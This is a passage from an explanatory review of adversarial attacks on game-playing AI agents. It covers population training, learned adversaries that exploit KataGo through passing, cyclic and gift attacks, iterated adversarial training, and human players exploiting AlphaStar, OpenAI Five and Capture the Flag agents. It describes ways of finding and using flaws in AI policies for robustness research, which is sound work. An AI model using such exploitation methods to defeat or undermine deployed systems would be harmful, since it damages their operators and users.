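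In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Attackers overtook the self-play agents after fewer than 15 million steps on average. Attacks generally took longer against protagonists trained with larger populations of opponents (20, 40, 60 and 80), though the results were noisy and the added time shrank at the larger sizes. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as against self-play.

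That protection took about 2 billion training steps in total with 80 opponents, compared with 25 million for self-play. It added less than 15 million steps to the attacker's work, so the defender needed more than 130 extra steps for each extra step the attacker needed.

Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the attackers' average score began to fall after about 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the better defence. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacks on self-play agents are less stable. This instability would not protect a self-play agent in practice, because an attacker can save its policy before it deteriorates. The population-trained agents still lost on average in the end, so even 80 opponents had only delayed the attack.

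Some self-play agents were also hard to attack from the start, while others were easy. Population training made the outcome more consistent, which is useful to a developer who can train only one agent. A developer who can train several could instead use self-play, attack every agent and keep the one that resists best. Training five such agents and running three full-length attacks on each would take 875 million steps, less than half the number needed to train one protagonist with 80 opponents. The selected agent might still be vulnerable to a fourth attack, but comparing it with the population-trained agent would be a fairer test of what the population adds.

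### When two opponents are enough

The second game, Simple Push, takes place on a flat surface with two landmarks. The defender knows which one is the target and tries to get close to it. The aggressor does not know, but tries to reach the target and keep the defender away.

At first the attack failed in this game. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send the other one of 50 meaningless signals at every step. The signals did not affect movement or the score, so an ideal player would ignore them, but they let adversaries confuse their victims. An adversary playing the defender scored almost twice as much as the defender that had trained with the victim. An adversary playing the aggressor was weak, probably because the aggressor has to infer the target from the defender's movements and is therefore easier to mislead than the defender.

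Population training made the aggressor much more robust. New attackers needed at least 25 million steps, as many as the aggressor's own training, to do better against it than its training opponents had, and even after 50 million steps their advantage was small. Populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 opponents all gave about the same protection, so the smallest was enough. It required three times the aggressor's own training in total, compared with 17 times for the largest.

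Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation, and that a little variety may be enough to overcome the weakness created by the signals. This seems plausible, because an agent trained against one opponent can come to rely on that opponent's signals, while two opponents that use the signals differently would teach it to ignore them. If so, training against two opponents may have worked because the flaw was artificial and unusually easy to fix.

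Both experiments used only one attack method, and Czempin and Gleave acknowledge that a stronger one might succeed. Three attackers per victim is also a small number. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which studied attackers that are not opponents in a game, compared six defences and found that attack settings that worked against one often failed against another. It therefore tested each agent against more than 2,000 attackers. If a defence appears to double the resources an attack needs, part of the increase may be due to attack settings that don't suit the new defence.

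### Dividing a fixed budget

Earlier work had found that adding more adversaries soon stopped helping. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained simulated robots to walk or run while adversaries disturbed their movements. They illustrate the need for several adversaries with a robot walking east in a wind. If a single adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and can fall when the wind stops. If different adversaries blow from the north and the south, the robot has to learn a gait that copes with either.

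When Vinitsky and colleagues trained one adversary per robot, the robots did well against their own adversary but badly against those from other training runs. Robots trained against three adversaries also did well against unfamiliar ones. These adversaries might have been weaker, so the researchers also tested the robots with changed friction on different parts of their bodies. The table shows the average rewards in these tests.

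| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

In further tests on Hopper with up to eleven adversaries, results were best with three and generally got worse with more. The total number of training steps stayed the same, so with eleven adversaries each got about an eleventh of them. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the robot then learned to exploit undertrained adversaries, but they did not establish this as the cause.

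Czempin and Gleave avoided this problem by fully training every opponent, and in Laser Tag they still saw gains with much larger populations. They also suggest that the early peak may occur because small disturbances to a robot's movements allow less strategic variety than a two-player game. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they used different tasks and measured different things. In *DiffFP*, Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) cite the same problems of heavy computation, diminishing returns and undertrained opponents as reasons to avoid a population. They instead use fictitious play with a network that can represent several distinct ways of acting.

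### Reusing old opponents

A population need not cost n + 1 times as much if its members are frozen copies from earlier in training. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, used this approach for two small drones, one chasing the other. Their method resembles PSRO but has no payoff table. In each of 13 generations, a new pursuer trains against the stored evaders and a new evader against the stored pursuers. The choice of opponents mixes equal sampling with the prioritized sampling of AlphaStar's league, so that opponent j appears with probability

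p(j) = 0.7/N + 0.3 · (1 − w_j)² / (sum of (1 − w_k)² over all N opponents)

where w_j is the learner's win rate against that opponent. If the learner beats nine opponents 90% of the time and a tenth only 20% of the time, the tenth appears in a third of the games and each of the others in about 7%.

The researchers compared prioritized sampling with choosing stored opponents with equal probability and with using only the latest opponent. All three methods had the same budget of 1.3 billion training steps, apart from about 6% extra to estimate the win rates. They then tested each method's final pursuer and evader against learned opponents from the other two methods, and took the lower of the two win rates. These lower rates averaged 59% for prioritized sampling, 40% for equal sampling and 27% for the latest opponent only. With more varied starting positions, they fell to 44%, 19% and 15%.

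This is good evidence that stored opponents help an agent face unfamiliar ones, with little extra overhead. But the unfamiliar opponents had not trained against the agents they met, so the test is much easier than the one Czempin and Gleave used. Each new generation also starts from the previous agent's weights, which saves time but makes the search less likely to find a completely different strategy.

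The pursuer drone also had a weakness, because including a strategy in a population does not ensure that the agent keeps practising against it. The researchers gave evaders that hovered, flew in circles or flew in figures of eight a shared win rate and a single entry in the formula. When the pursuer became good at catching the moving ones, the whole group appeared less often, and the pursuer became worse at catching a drone that hovered. Giving the hovering drone its own entry fixed this.

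Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew the controllers on real drones 42 times. The prioritized pursuer caught a human-controlled drone in all three attempts, and the evader escaped a human-controlled pursuer in all three. But the human pilots gave simpler movement commands and could not match the learned controllers' agility, so the researchers treat these flights only as a check that the drones react sensibly.

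### What determines the size needed

Czempin and Gleave ask whether the population has to grow with the number of possible situations in a game or with the number of broad strategies. If it has to grow with the number of situations, the defence would be impractical for complex games, because there would be more opponents to train and each would take longer. They think it is more likely to depend on the number of strategies. The bigger-number game used to slow down double oracle has very simple rules but requires many strategies, while a visually complex video game may have only a few sensible plans.

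Their own results fit this view, but two games are too few to establish it. Observation size also matters in another way, since adding the signals in Simple Push made the agent vulnerable without creating any new sensible strategy. Two opponents were enough to remove most of that vulnerability. A more informative experiment would vary the number of signals while keeping the strategies the same, then vary the number of useful strategies while keeping the observations the same, and measure the population size needed each time.

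Counting strategies may still be too simple, because some are much harder for a learner to find. Suppose each opponent, trained from its own random seed, has an independent 5% chance of discovering a certain attack. All 20 opponents in a population would miss it 36% of the time, and all 80 in a larger one less than 2% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, all 80 would miss it 92% of the time. Real opponents adapt to the protagonist, so their chances are not fixed, but this would explain why each extra opponent helps less than the last. It also suggests that different learning methods or starting points could help more than additional seeds.

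New attackers trained with the same learning method will usually miss the rare attack too, so testing against them can make the protagonist look safer than it is, especially against people. Czempin and Gleave point out that a developer can limit how often outsiders play against an agent, which would make an attack requiring millions of games impractical. The limit would be much less effective against someone who needs only a few dozen games.

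An agent can also beat most people in at least one complex game without population-based training. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid describe an agent that reached first place on a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players in a strategy game with hidden information. They replaced population-based self-play with a generic policy-gradient method. However, a leaderboard measures average success and does not show how exploitable the agent is.

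## Learned attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, to find out whether a superhuman agent has the same kind of gap as the simulated robots. Their attacker had the extra advantage of being able to feed any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, although it could not read the network's weights. Anyone who runs the program on their own computer has this much access.

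In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo learns by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo matches a top-100 European player without search, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

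### Learning to beat a frozen program

In self-play, a network learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues instead used a method they call victim-play. Their adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

The researchers also changed the search. When KataGo looks ahead, it models its opponent as choosing moves the way it does. This would mislead an attacker that relies on KataGo making a mistake the attacker would not make. The adversary's search therefore draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network. This predicts KataGo exactly if it plays without search, but underestimates its strength if it searches. A more accurate version reruns KataGo's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits in that search, so the researchers mostly used the faster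 version.

The adversary started from random weights, partly to encourage it to explore. A random player loses essentially every game to KataGo, so the results give it little guidance. KataGo's training code also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point, so the adversary can learn something about Go from a lost game. The researchers also used a curriculum in which the adversary first faced an early version of KataGo and moved on to a later version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the final version playing without search, the curriculum gradually increased KataGo's visits.

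### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

This adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves a few stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controls. In a game between people, the players would agree that these stones are doomed and remove them. Under the computer rules used in these games, the stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. KataGo passes before capturing them, the adversary also passes, and the corner is enough for the adversary to win.

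Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that KataGo was simply following human custom, because it had trained under these rules, received them as an input, and had its options for human-style play switched off. They easily patched the flaw by adding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the patched program won all 1,000 games against the adversary. They then ran the whole attack again on the patched program.

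### The cyclic attack

The second adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. An amateur would easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary then captures the entire ring, which decides the game.

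KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The website *Adversarial policies in Go*, which presents the games, notes that the estimate can stay high for many moves after the position can no longer be saved.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests.

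| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so they could be off by 10 percentage points or more. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The patch against early passing made little difference, since the adversary still won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

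These results also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player plays black equally often, the value of the game is 0. The adversary's 97.3% win rate is then an average score of about 0.95 per game, out of a possible 1.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues later used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%. The comparison matters because beating KataGo by training a better Go program for longer would not reveal a hidden flaw. Human amateurs lose to KataGo but beat the adversary, so the adversary is not simply a better player. Members of the public confirmed its weakness by playing a copy of it on an online Go server.

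Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted its opponents' replies. KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalls that the problem with ring-shaped groups was first noticed in 2020 or 2021 and that other self-play programs had it too. People have since used the attack against several of these programs.

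### Approximate best response

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues developed a similar attack called approximate best response. It freezes the agent under test and trains an opponent with the methods of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. As in the attack on KataGo, the opponent's search uses the frozen agent's policy to predict that agent's moves. In Go, they tested the method on a private replica of AlphaZero. Their attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits is at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

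The lower win rate does not show that the replica was more robust than KataGo, because the same method had missed about a third of the available gain in one of the poker tests. Wang and colleagues also had an easier curriculum, because KataGo's developers publish its old versions and the adversary could practise on those first. The studies' shared result is more informative than the difference in win rates. Each team attacked a separately trained program and found opponents that beat very strong play more often than not.

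### Seeding self-play with the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They added more positions as online players found new versions of the attack, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits.

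Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the seeded networks, and it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. The table shows the original result and the results after this further training.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with much more search by KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before seeding | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
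| May 2023 | 47% | 18% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The figures after May 2023 show that more than a year of seeding had not removed the flaw. Their rise does not mean that seeding made KataGo weaker, since each row has a different adversary with a different amount of training. All of these adversaries still used rings, but of different shapes. The one in the last row builds an unusually large ring and needed only 293 GPU-days of further training. That is less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, or 9% if the training of the earlier adversaries that this one built on is included.

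Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. They started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new adversary creates a position where KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's that had seemed lost survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell quickly with more search. The mistake is hard to explain because KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves it forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo.

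After KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to the training games, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero by May 2024, and the win rate of the cyclic attack on the December network fell from 65% to 3%. The adversary with the larger ring was trained after this repair and beat the repaired network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding depends on people noticing an attack and writing down positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried an automatic method, iterated adversarial training, which comes closest to training a superhuman Go program against successive exploiters. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, then repeated two steps.

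1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, until its win rate against the adversary stops rising.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up its budget.

After nine rounds, the final KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary when it had at least 16 visits, and with 256 visits it lost only a few percent of games. It still resisted old attacks, probably because games from all nine rounds stayed in its training data. This protection made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

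The ninth adversary, which trained against this final version, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training all nine adversaries took 26% of the victim's training compute, and the last round alone took less than 4%.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked the final KataGo with two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions. One started from the same early version that led to the gift attack. That version had not yet learned to exploit rings, but the adversary rediscovered how to do so. It leaves many of its own stones one move from capture while KataGo builds a long, winding ring around the board. Eventually KataGo protects a connection within the ring when it should be capturing stones, and it loses the whole ring. This adversary was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. The other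 adversary, which passes on its first few moves, won 91%.

When KataGo used 4,096 visits, however, these two adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games. The nine rounds thus made KataGo harder to attack when it searches deeply, although the ninth adversary shows that it was still vulnerable. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly learned a strategy that worked against deep search. The newer adversaries might or might not have made a similar jump with more training, so it is hard to tell whether their attacks failed or were unfinished.

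### Changing the network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack used convolutional networks, although for two commercial programs this is only probable. These networks build up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, but a ring of stones can stretch across most of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

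The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary had not trained against it, but still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This attack took a lot of compute, given that the transformer itself had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The flaw also appears on a small board with no adversary playing. Tseng and colleagues built a position by hand on an 11 by 11 board, in which Black was winning and White had a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When they moved a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%.

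A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested one on 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary. They estimated the attack's chance of success at 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. However, recorded games test only a fixed attack. Seeding had also stopped fixed attacks almost completely, but adversaries trained against the seeded networks then beat them.

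KataGo has changed considerably since these experiments. Its training site announced a larger type of network in May 2024 and further strong networks in March and April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has released a transformer design that misreads complicated fights less often. These are improvements in ordinary strength. The ratings on KataGo's site come from games between KataGo networks, none of which was trained to exploit another, so a higher rating would not show whether the cyclic weakness remains. The vision transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that a new architecture has removed it.

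### Why new attacks keep working

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play discourages exploration, which is consistent with the cyclic attack, since a program that never encounters ring-shaped groups in training cannot learn to evaluate them. Their transformer had a similar gap in its opening play, and lost one of its games against professionals after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo had the same problem, which its developers fixed by starting some self-play games from that sequence, but the transformer was trained without those positions.

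But self-play may not be the only cause of this gap. The networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned by imitating a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still seemed highly vulnerable. Rings of this kind are presumably rare in human games too. A comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* gives an explanation that fits both cases. The network may learn a shortcut that passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. This would work in more than 99.9% of positions, so training would rarely correct it. In a ring, the same information could travel full circle and return as if it were new. If that is right, the cause is a lack of examples combined with a network that learns the shortcut easily. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the lack of examples matters more.

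A lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation, though, because KataGo kept losing after it had seen many rings. Tseng and colleagues note that the cyclic attacks look much alike to a person, and that anyone who knows how to stop one could almost certainly stop the others. KataGo seems to learn each variation more or less separately. Training on two quite different sets of examples also left it with some of the same weaknesses. The ninth adversary, which had trained only against the network from the nine rounds, also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, whose defence was based on hand-written positions.

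The nine rounds may also have included too few good attacks. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to train the defences. To save compute, Tseng and colleagues cut short several of the later attacks. The fifth to eighth adversaries trained against KataGo at no more than 64 visits, whereas KataGo used 300 visits when it trained against them. KataGo won about 97% of its games against the eighth adversary throughout the last defensive round, so it had little left to learn from that opponent. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of four or five serious attacks than of nine.

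These explanations are hard to separate because a program that generalized better would need to train against fewer attacks. The number of attacks matters most if the supply of rings that KataGo misevaluates is limited. Each attack in this experiment took about 570 GPU-days on average, so a developer could train 38 more with the estimated compute used to train the original KataGo. If the win rate of new adversaries fell steadily over those rounds, the main problem was too few attacks. If the 38th adversary won as often as the ninth and took no more compute to train, better generalization would be the only practical solution.

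This test would be easier to run if attacks took less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches directly for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. In Go, a similar method might supply positions for seeding much faster than people can write them, but it would not show whether an opponent could steer the game into those positions.

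The tests also used a narrow range of attacks, since every adversary against KataGo came from the same basic algorithm. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* found in other tasks that attack settings which work against one defence often fail against another. KataGo's good results at 4,096 visits against the two fresh adversaries may therefore be partly due to attack settings chosen for a different victim.

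### What a league or PSRO could add

KataGo's training used neither a league nor PSRO. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest that such methods might be more robust. The nine rounds give some indication of which parts of these methods would help.

PSRO's weighting of stored opponents would have helped little, because the final KataGo already beat its old attackers and lost to new ones. Mixing the stored versions of KataGo would probably not have helped either. The ninth adversary could beat all of them, even at 4,096 visits, and an opponent that beats every member of a population also beats every mixture of them. PSRO would therefore have needed new policies for KataGo, which would come from the same kind of training that had failed to generalize.

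A league could make the attacks more varied. AlphaStar had several exploiters at once and regularly reset them to their starting network, whereas each adversary in the nine rounds continued from the one before. Tseng and colleagues suspect that some of their adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Regular resets would make this less likely, but they would not guarantee a new kind of attack, since the fresh adversary rediscovered rings.

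The choice of starting network could matter even more. AlphaStar's exploiters begin as competent players, but this may not suit Go. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own network, its win rate did not improve over 50 million training steps, though other adversaries had made clear progress by then. The successful cyclic adversary had started from random weights and never became good at Go. A Go league whose exploiters all began as strong players might therefore miss the cyclic attack, for much the same reason that self-play did. Starting some exploiters from random weights would give the league a better chance of finding it, but the original attack took more than 2,000 GPU-days that way, and a league would have to run many such searches.

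## What human opponents have found

The Go adversaries could query a copy of their victim's network, and most of them trained for hundreds of GPU-days. People can do neither, but they can reason about an opponent's habits, discuss them with other players and copy a plan that has worked. Their opportunity to do this depends on the design of the test. They have almost no chance to adapt if they meet an anonymous opponent once, but a good chance if they play the same agent for hours.

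| Test | Amount of play | Did people know they were playing an AI? | Could they replay the same agent? | Had a machine shown them an attack? | Result for the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar against two professionals, December 2018 | 5 games each | Yes | No, each game had a new agent | No | Lost all 10 |
| Final AlphaStar on Battle.net, 2019 | 90 games | No | Only by chance | No | Won 29 (32%) |
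| OpenAI Five, open to the public, April 2019 | 7,257 games | Yes | Yes, for four days | No | Won 42 (0.6%) |
| Capture the Flag, one fixed map | About six hours | Yes | Yes | No | Won consistently by the end |
| Capture the Flag, new map every game | Up to twelve hours of practice in all | Yes | Yes | No | Won 25% |
| Go expert against a KataGo bot | 15 games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Won 14 (93%) |

The win rates cannot be used to rank the agents. Battle.net, for example, pairs players of similar rating, so even an excellent player loses a fair number of games there.

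### AlphaStar on Battle.net

Vinyals and colleagues entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online system, at three stages of its training. The network that only imitated human games played 30 games with each race. The agents trained in the league played 60 games with each race after 27 days and 30 with each after 44 days. In the last stage, they won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. This put them above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

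The opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment, but AlphaStar used an anonymous account, so they did not know when they were playing it. AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games of the second stage, and the researchers stopped that test even though its rating was still rising. For the final stage they spread the games over several accounts. They wanted to measure AlphaStar's strength against opponents who were not adapting to it, and they acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play.

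Such a test can easily miss a serious weakness. If one player in 100 uses a strategy that always beats AlphaStar, there is a 40% chance that nobody uses it in 90 games, and if somebody does, one extra loss hardly changes the rating. Yet a player who knew about the weakness could win every time. The Battle.net games may well contain such strategies, since the developers of ROA-Star noticed people beating AlphaStar easily with uncommon tactics such as the cannon rush. Those players had no reason to think they had found anything special, and no reliable way to try the same tactic against AlphaStar again.

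The professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz knew they were playing AlphaStar when they faced an earlier version of it in December 2018. It beat each of them by five games to none. DeepMind drew a different agent from its league for every game, so a weakness that a player noticed in one game might be absent from the next. This is a legitimate defence, much the same as playing a mixture of stored policies, but it meant that neither player could study one agent over several games. MaNa said afterwards that the match had shown how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

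MaNa won a further game in January 2019, against a new agent that had trained for only seven days. The earlier agents could see everything visible to their units at once, but this one had to move a camera around the map as people do. MaNa scouted carefully and flew two Immortals, which are slow but powerful ground units, into the agent's base in a transport. The agent handled these raids badly. Meanwhile, MaNa built a large army of Immortals, which overpowered the agent's army of mostly Stalkers, a lighter unit.

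DeepMind's internal ratings had placed the camera version above both professionals and almost level with the version that needed no camera, so they did not predict MaNa's win. One game cannot show why he won. The new agent may have been weaker than its rating suggested, or MaNa may have learned from his five earlier defeats how agents from this league tend to play.

### OpenAI Five against the public

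OpenAI set out to test what the Battle.net games had not. Its program, OpenAI Five, plays Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the other team's main building. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training, which used neither a league nor exploiters. The program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The researchers also randomized parts of the training games, such as which heroes took part and what they bought, to prepare it for the variety of human play.

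On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) then announced that anyone could play it for four days, saying it wanted, among other things, to learn how far people could exploit it or reliably beat it. The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one bot. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, predicted that somebody would find a simple trick that the program handled badly.

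OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun, but excluding these lowers its win rate only to 99.0%. A more important limitation is that the average team played just 2.3 games, so most teams had little chance to learn how OpenAI Five played. The same was true of opponents on Battle.net, but these teams knew who they were playing.

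The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Overall, 29 teams won 42 games. One team won ten in a row and the other 28 shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once. The streak was unlikely to be luck, because even a team with an equal chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

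ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team played. The players spread out to attack along separate paths and avoided group fights, which OpenAI Five was very good at. They killed the small computer-controlled soldiers marching towards their base before the soldiers could reach it. Buildings are much harder to damage without these soldiers nearby, so OpenAI Five struggled to finish its attacks. The players also used invisibility to escape and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had exposed the main building, OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

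The program may have had part of this weakness for some time. The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* reports that the program's five heroes seemed reluctant to split up when it lost to two professional teams in August 2018. A group that stays together has trouble defending several places at once. By April 2019, OpenAI had trained a new version with eight times as much computation. It won 99.9% of its games against the August version, although changes to the game's rules favoured the newer one. If the two weaknesses are related, the program became far better at beating the August version without learning to deal with an opponent who spreads out.

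Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. This seems right, since players shared weaknesses on Reddit and Discord throughout the four days, yet only one team managed a long streak. GamesBeat reports that 63% of the winning players held the game's highest rank. An ordinary team evidently could not beat OpenAI Five just by knowing that it had trouble with invisibility, although the strategy might have spread if the matches had continued for a month.

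Two features of the test make it hard to judge the training method from this result. Hand-written rules controlled some of the program's decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, and Brockman acknowledged that more training would not fix weaknesses in those rules. The matches also used a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once, so people had fewer strategies to try than in a normal game.

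### Practising against a fixed pair of agents

Jaderberg and colleagues trained their Capture the Flag agents in a population of 30 and first tested them in a tournament with 40 experienced video game players. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents. The researchers then let two professional game testers practise for hours against the same two agents and talk to each other freely while they played.

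In one test, the testers played every game on a single complicated map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours, enough time for about 70 games, the testers were winning consistently. They had watched which routes the agents preferred, mapped them, and coordinated their captures to avoid them. In the other test, the map changed every game, as it had in the agents' training. The testers found no reliable strategy, winning 25% of games and drawing 6.3%. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) conflates the two tests and gives the 25% figure for a single complex map, which makes the agents look much harder to exploit than they were.

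The agents probably have preferred routes on new maps too, but a person needs many games to learn them, and a five-minute game on an unfamiliar map is too short. Changing the map seems to have protected the agents without removing the habit that the testers exploited. Anyone who could play repeatedly on one of those maps might well beat the agents there.

The agents also reacted faster than people, taking an average of 258 milliseconds to respond to an opponent who came into view, compared with 559 for people. They were more accurate too, with 80% of their shots hitting, compared with 48%. By keeping away from the agents' routes, the testers had fewer direct encounters, in which they would have been at a disadvantage. However, the agents still had a higher win rate than people when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, so their success did not depend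 only on accuracy.

### Copying an attack in Go

In the StarCraft, Dota 2 and Capture the Flag tests, people had to find weaknesses themselves, but in Go a learned adversary had already found one. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers behind that adversary, studied records of its games and then used the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues report that he won 14 of 15 games against a customized version of KataGo, the strongest bot available on the Go server KGS at the time.

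Pelrine also won after giving this bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would win practically every game against any opponent. In further games, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

A person can adapt the attack to a new program better than the adversary that discovered it can. When the adversary played Leela Zero, its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and it rarely won. Pelrine had learned a plan that didn't depend on predicting a particular opponent. The plan was to get the program to build a ring, surround it, and hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used the same idea to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop a plan against a public program and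 use it on a private one.

Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the attack, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many amateurs and professionals used it. This shows that the attack is hard to find by accident, but it is weaker evidence that people could not have found it, because most of them were using KataGo to practise or analyse their games, not to look for flaws. Somebody had noticed the trouble with ring-shaped groups earlier, but a player would still have needed a plan for producing such positions on purpose.

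Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random moves around the edge of the board or mirrored the opponent's moves, an old trick among human players. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of these strategies worked well once KataGo used at least four visits per move. A person trying quick ideas against the full program would probably have concluded that it was sound.

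Tseng and colleagues describe Pelrine's later attempts to copy attacks on programs with defences. The KataGo network in the table is the December 2023 version, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year.

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Gift attack | 1 | Won |
| KataGo | Gift attack | 256 and 512 | Failed in several attempts |
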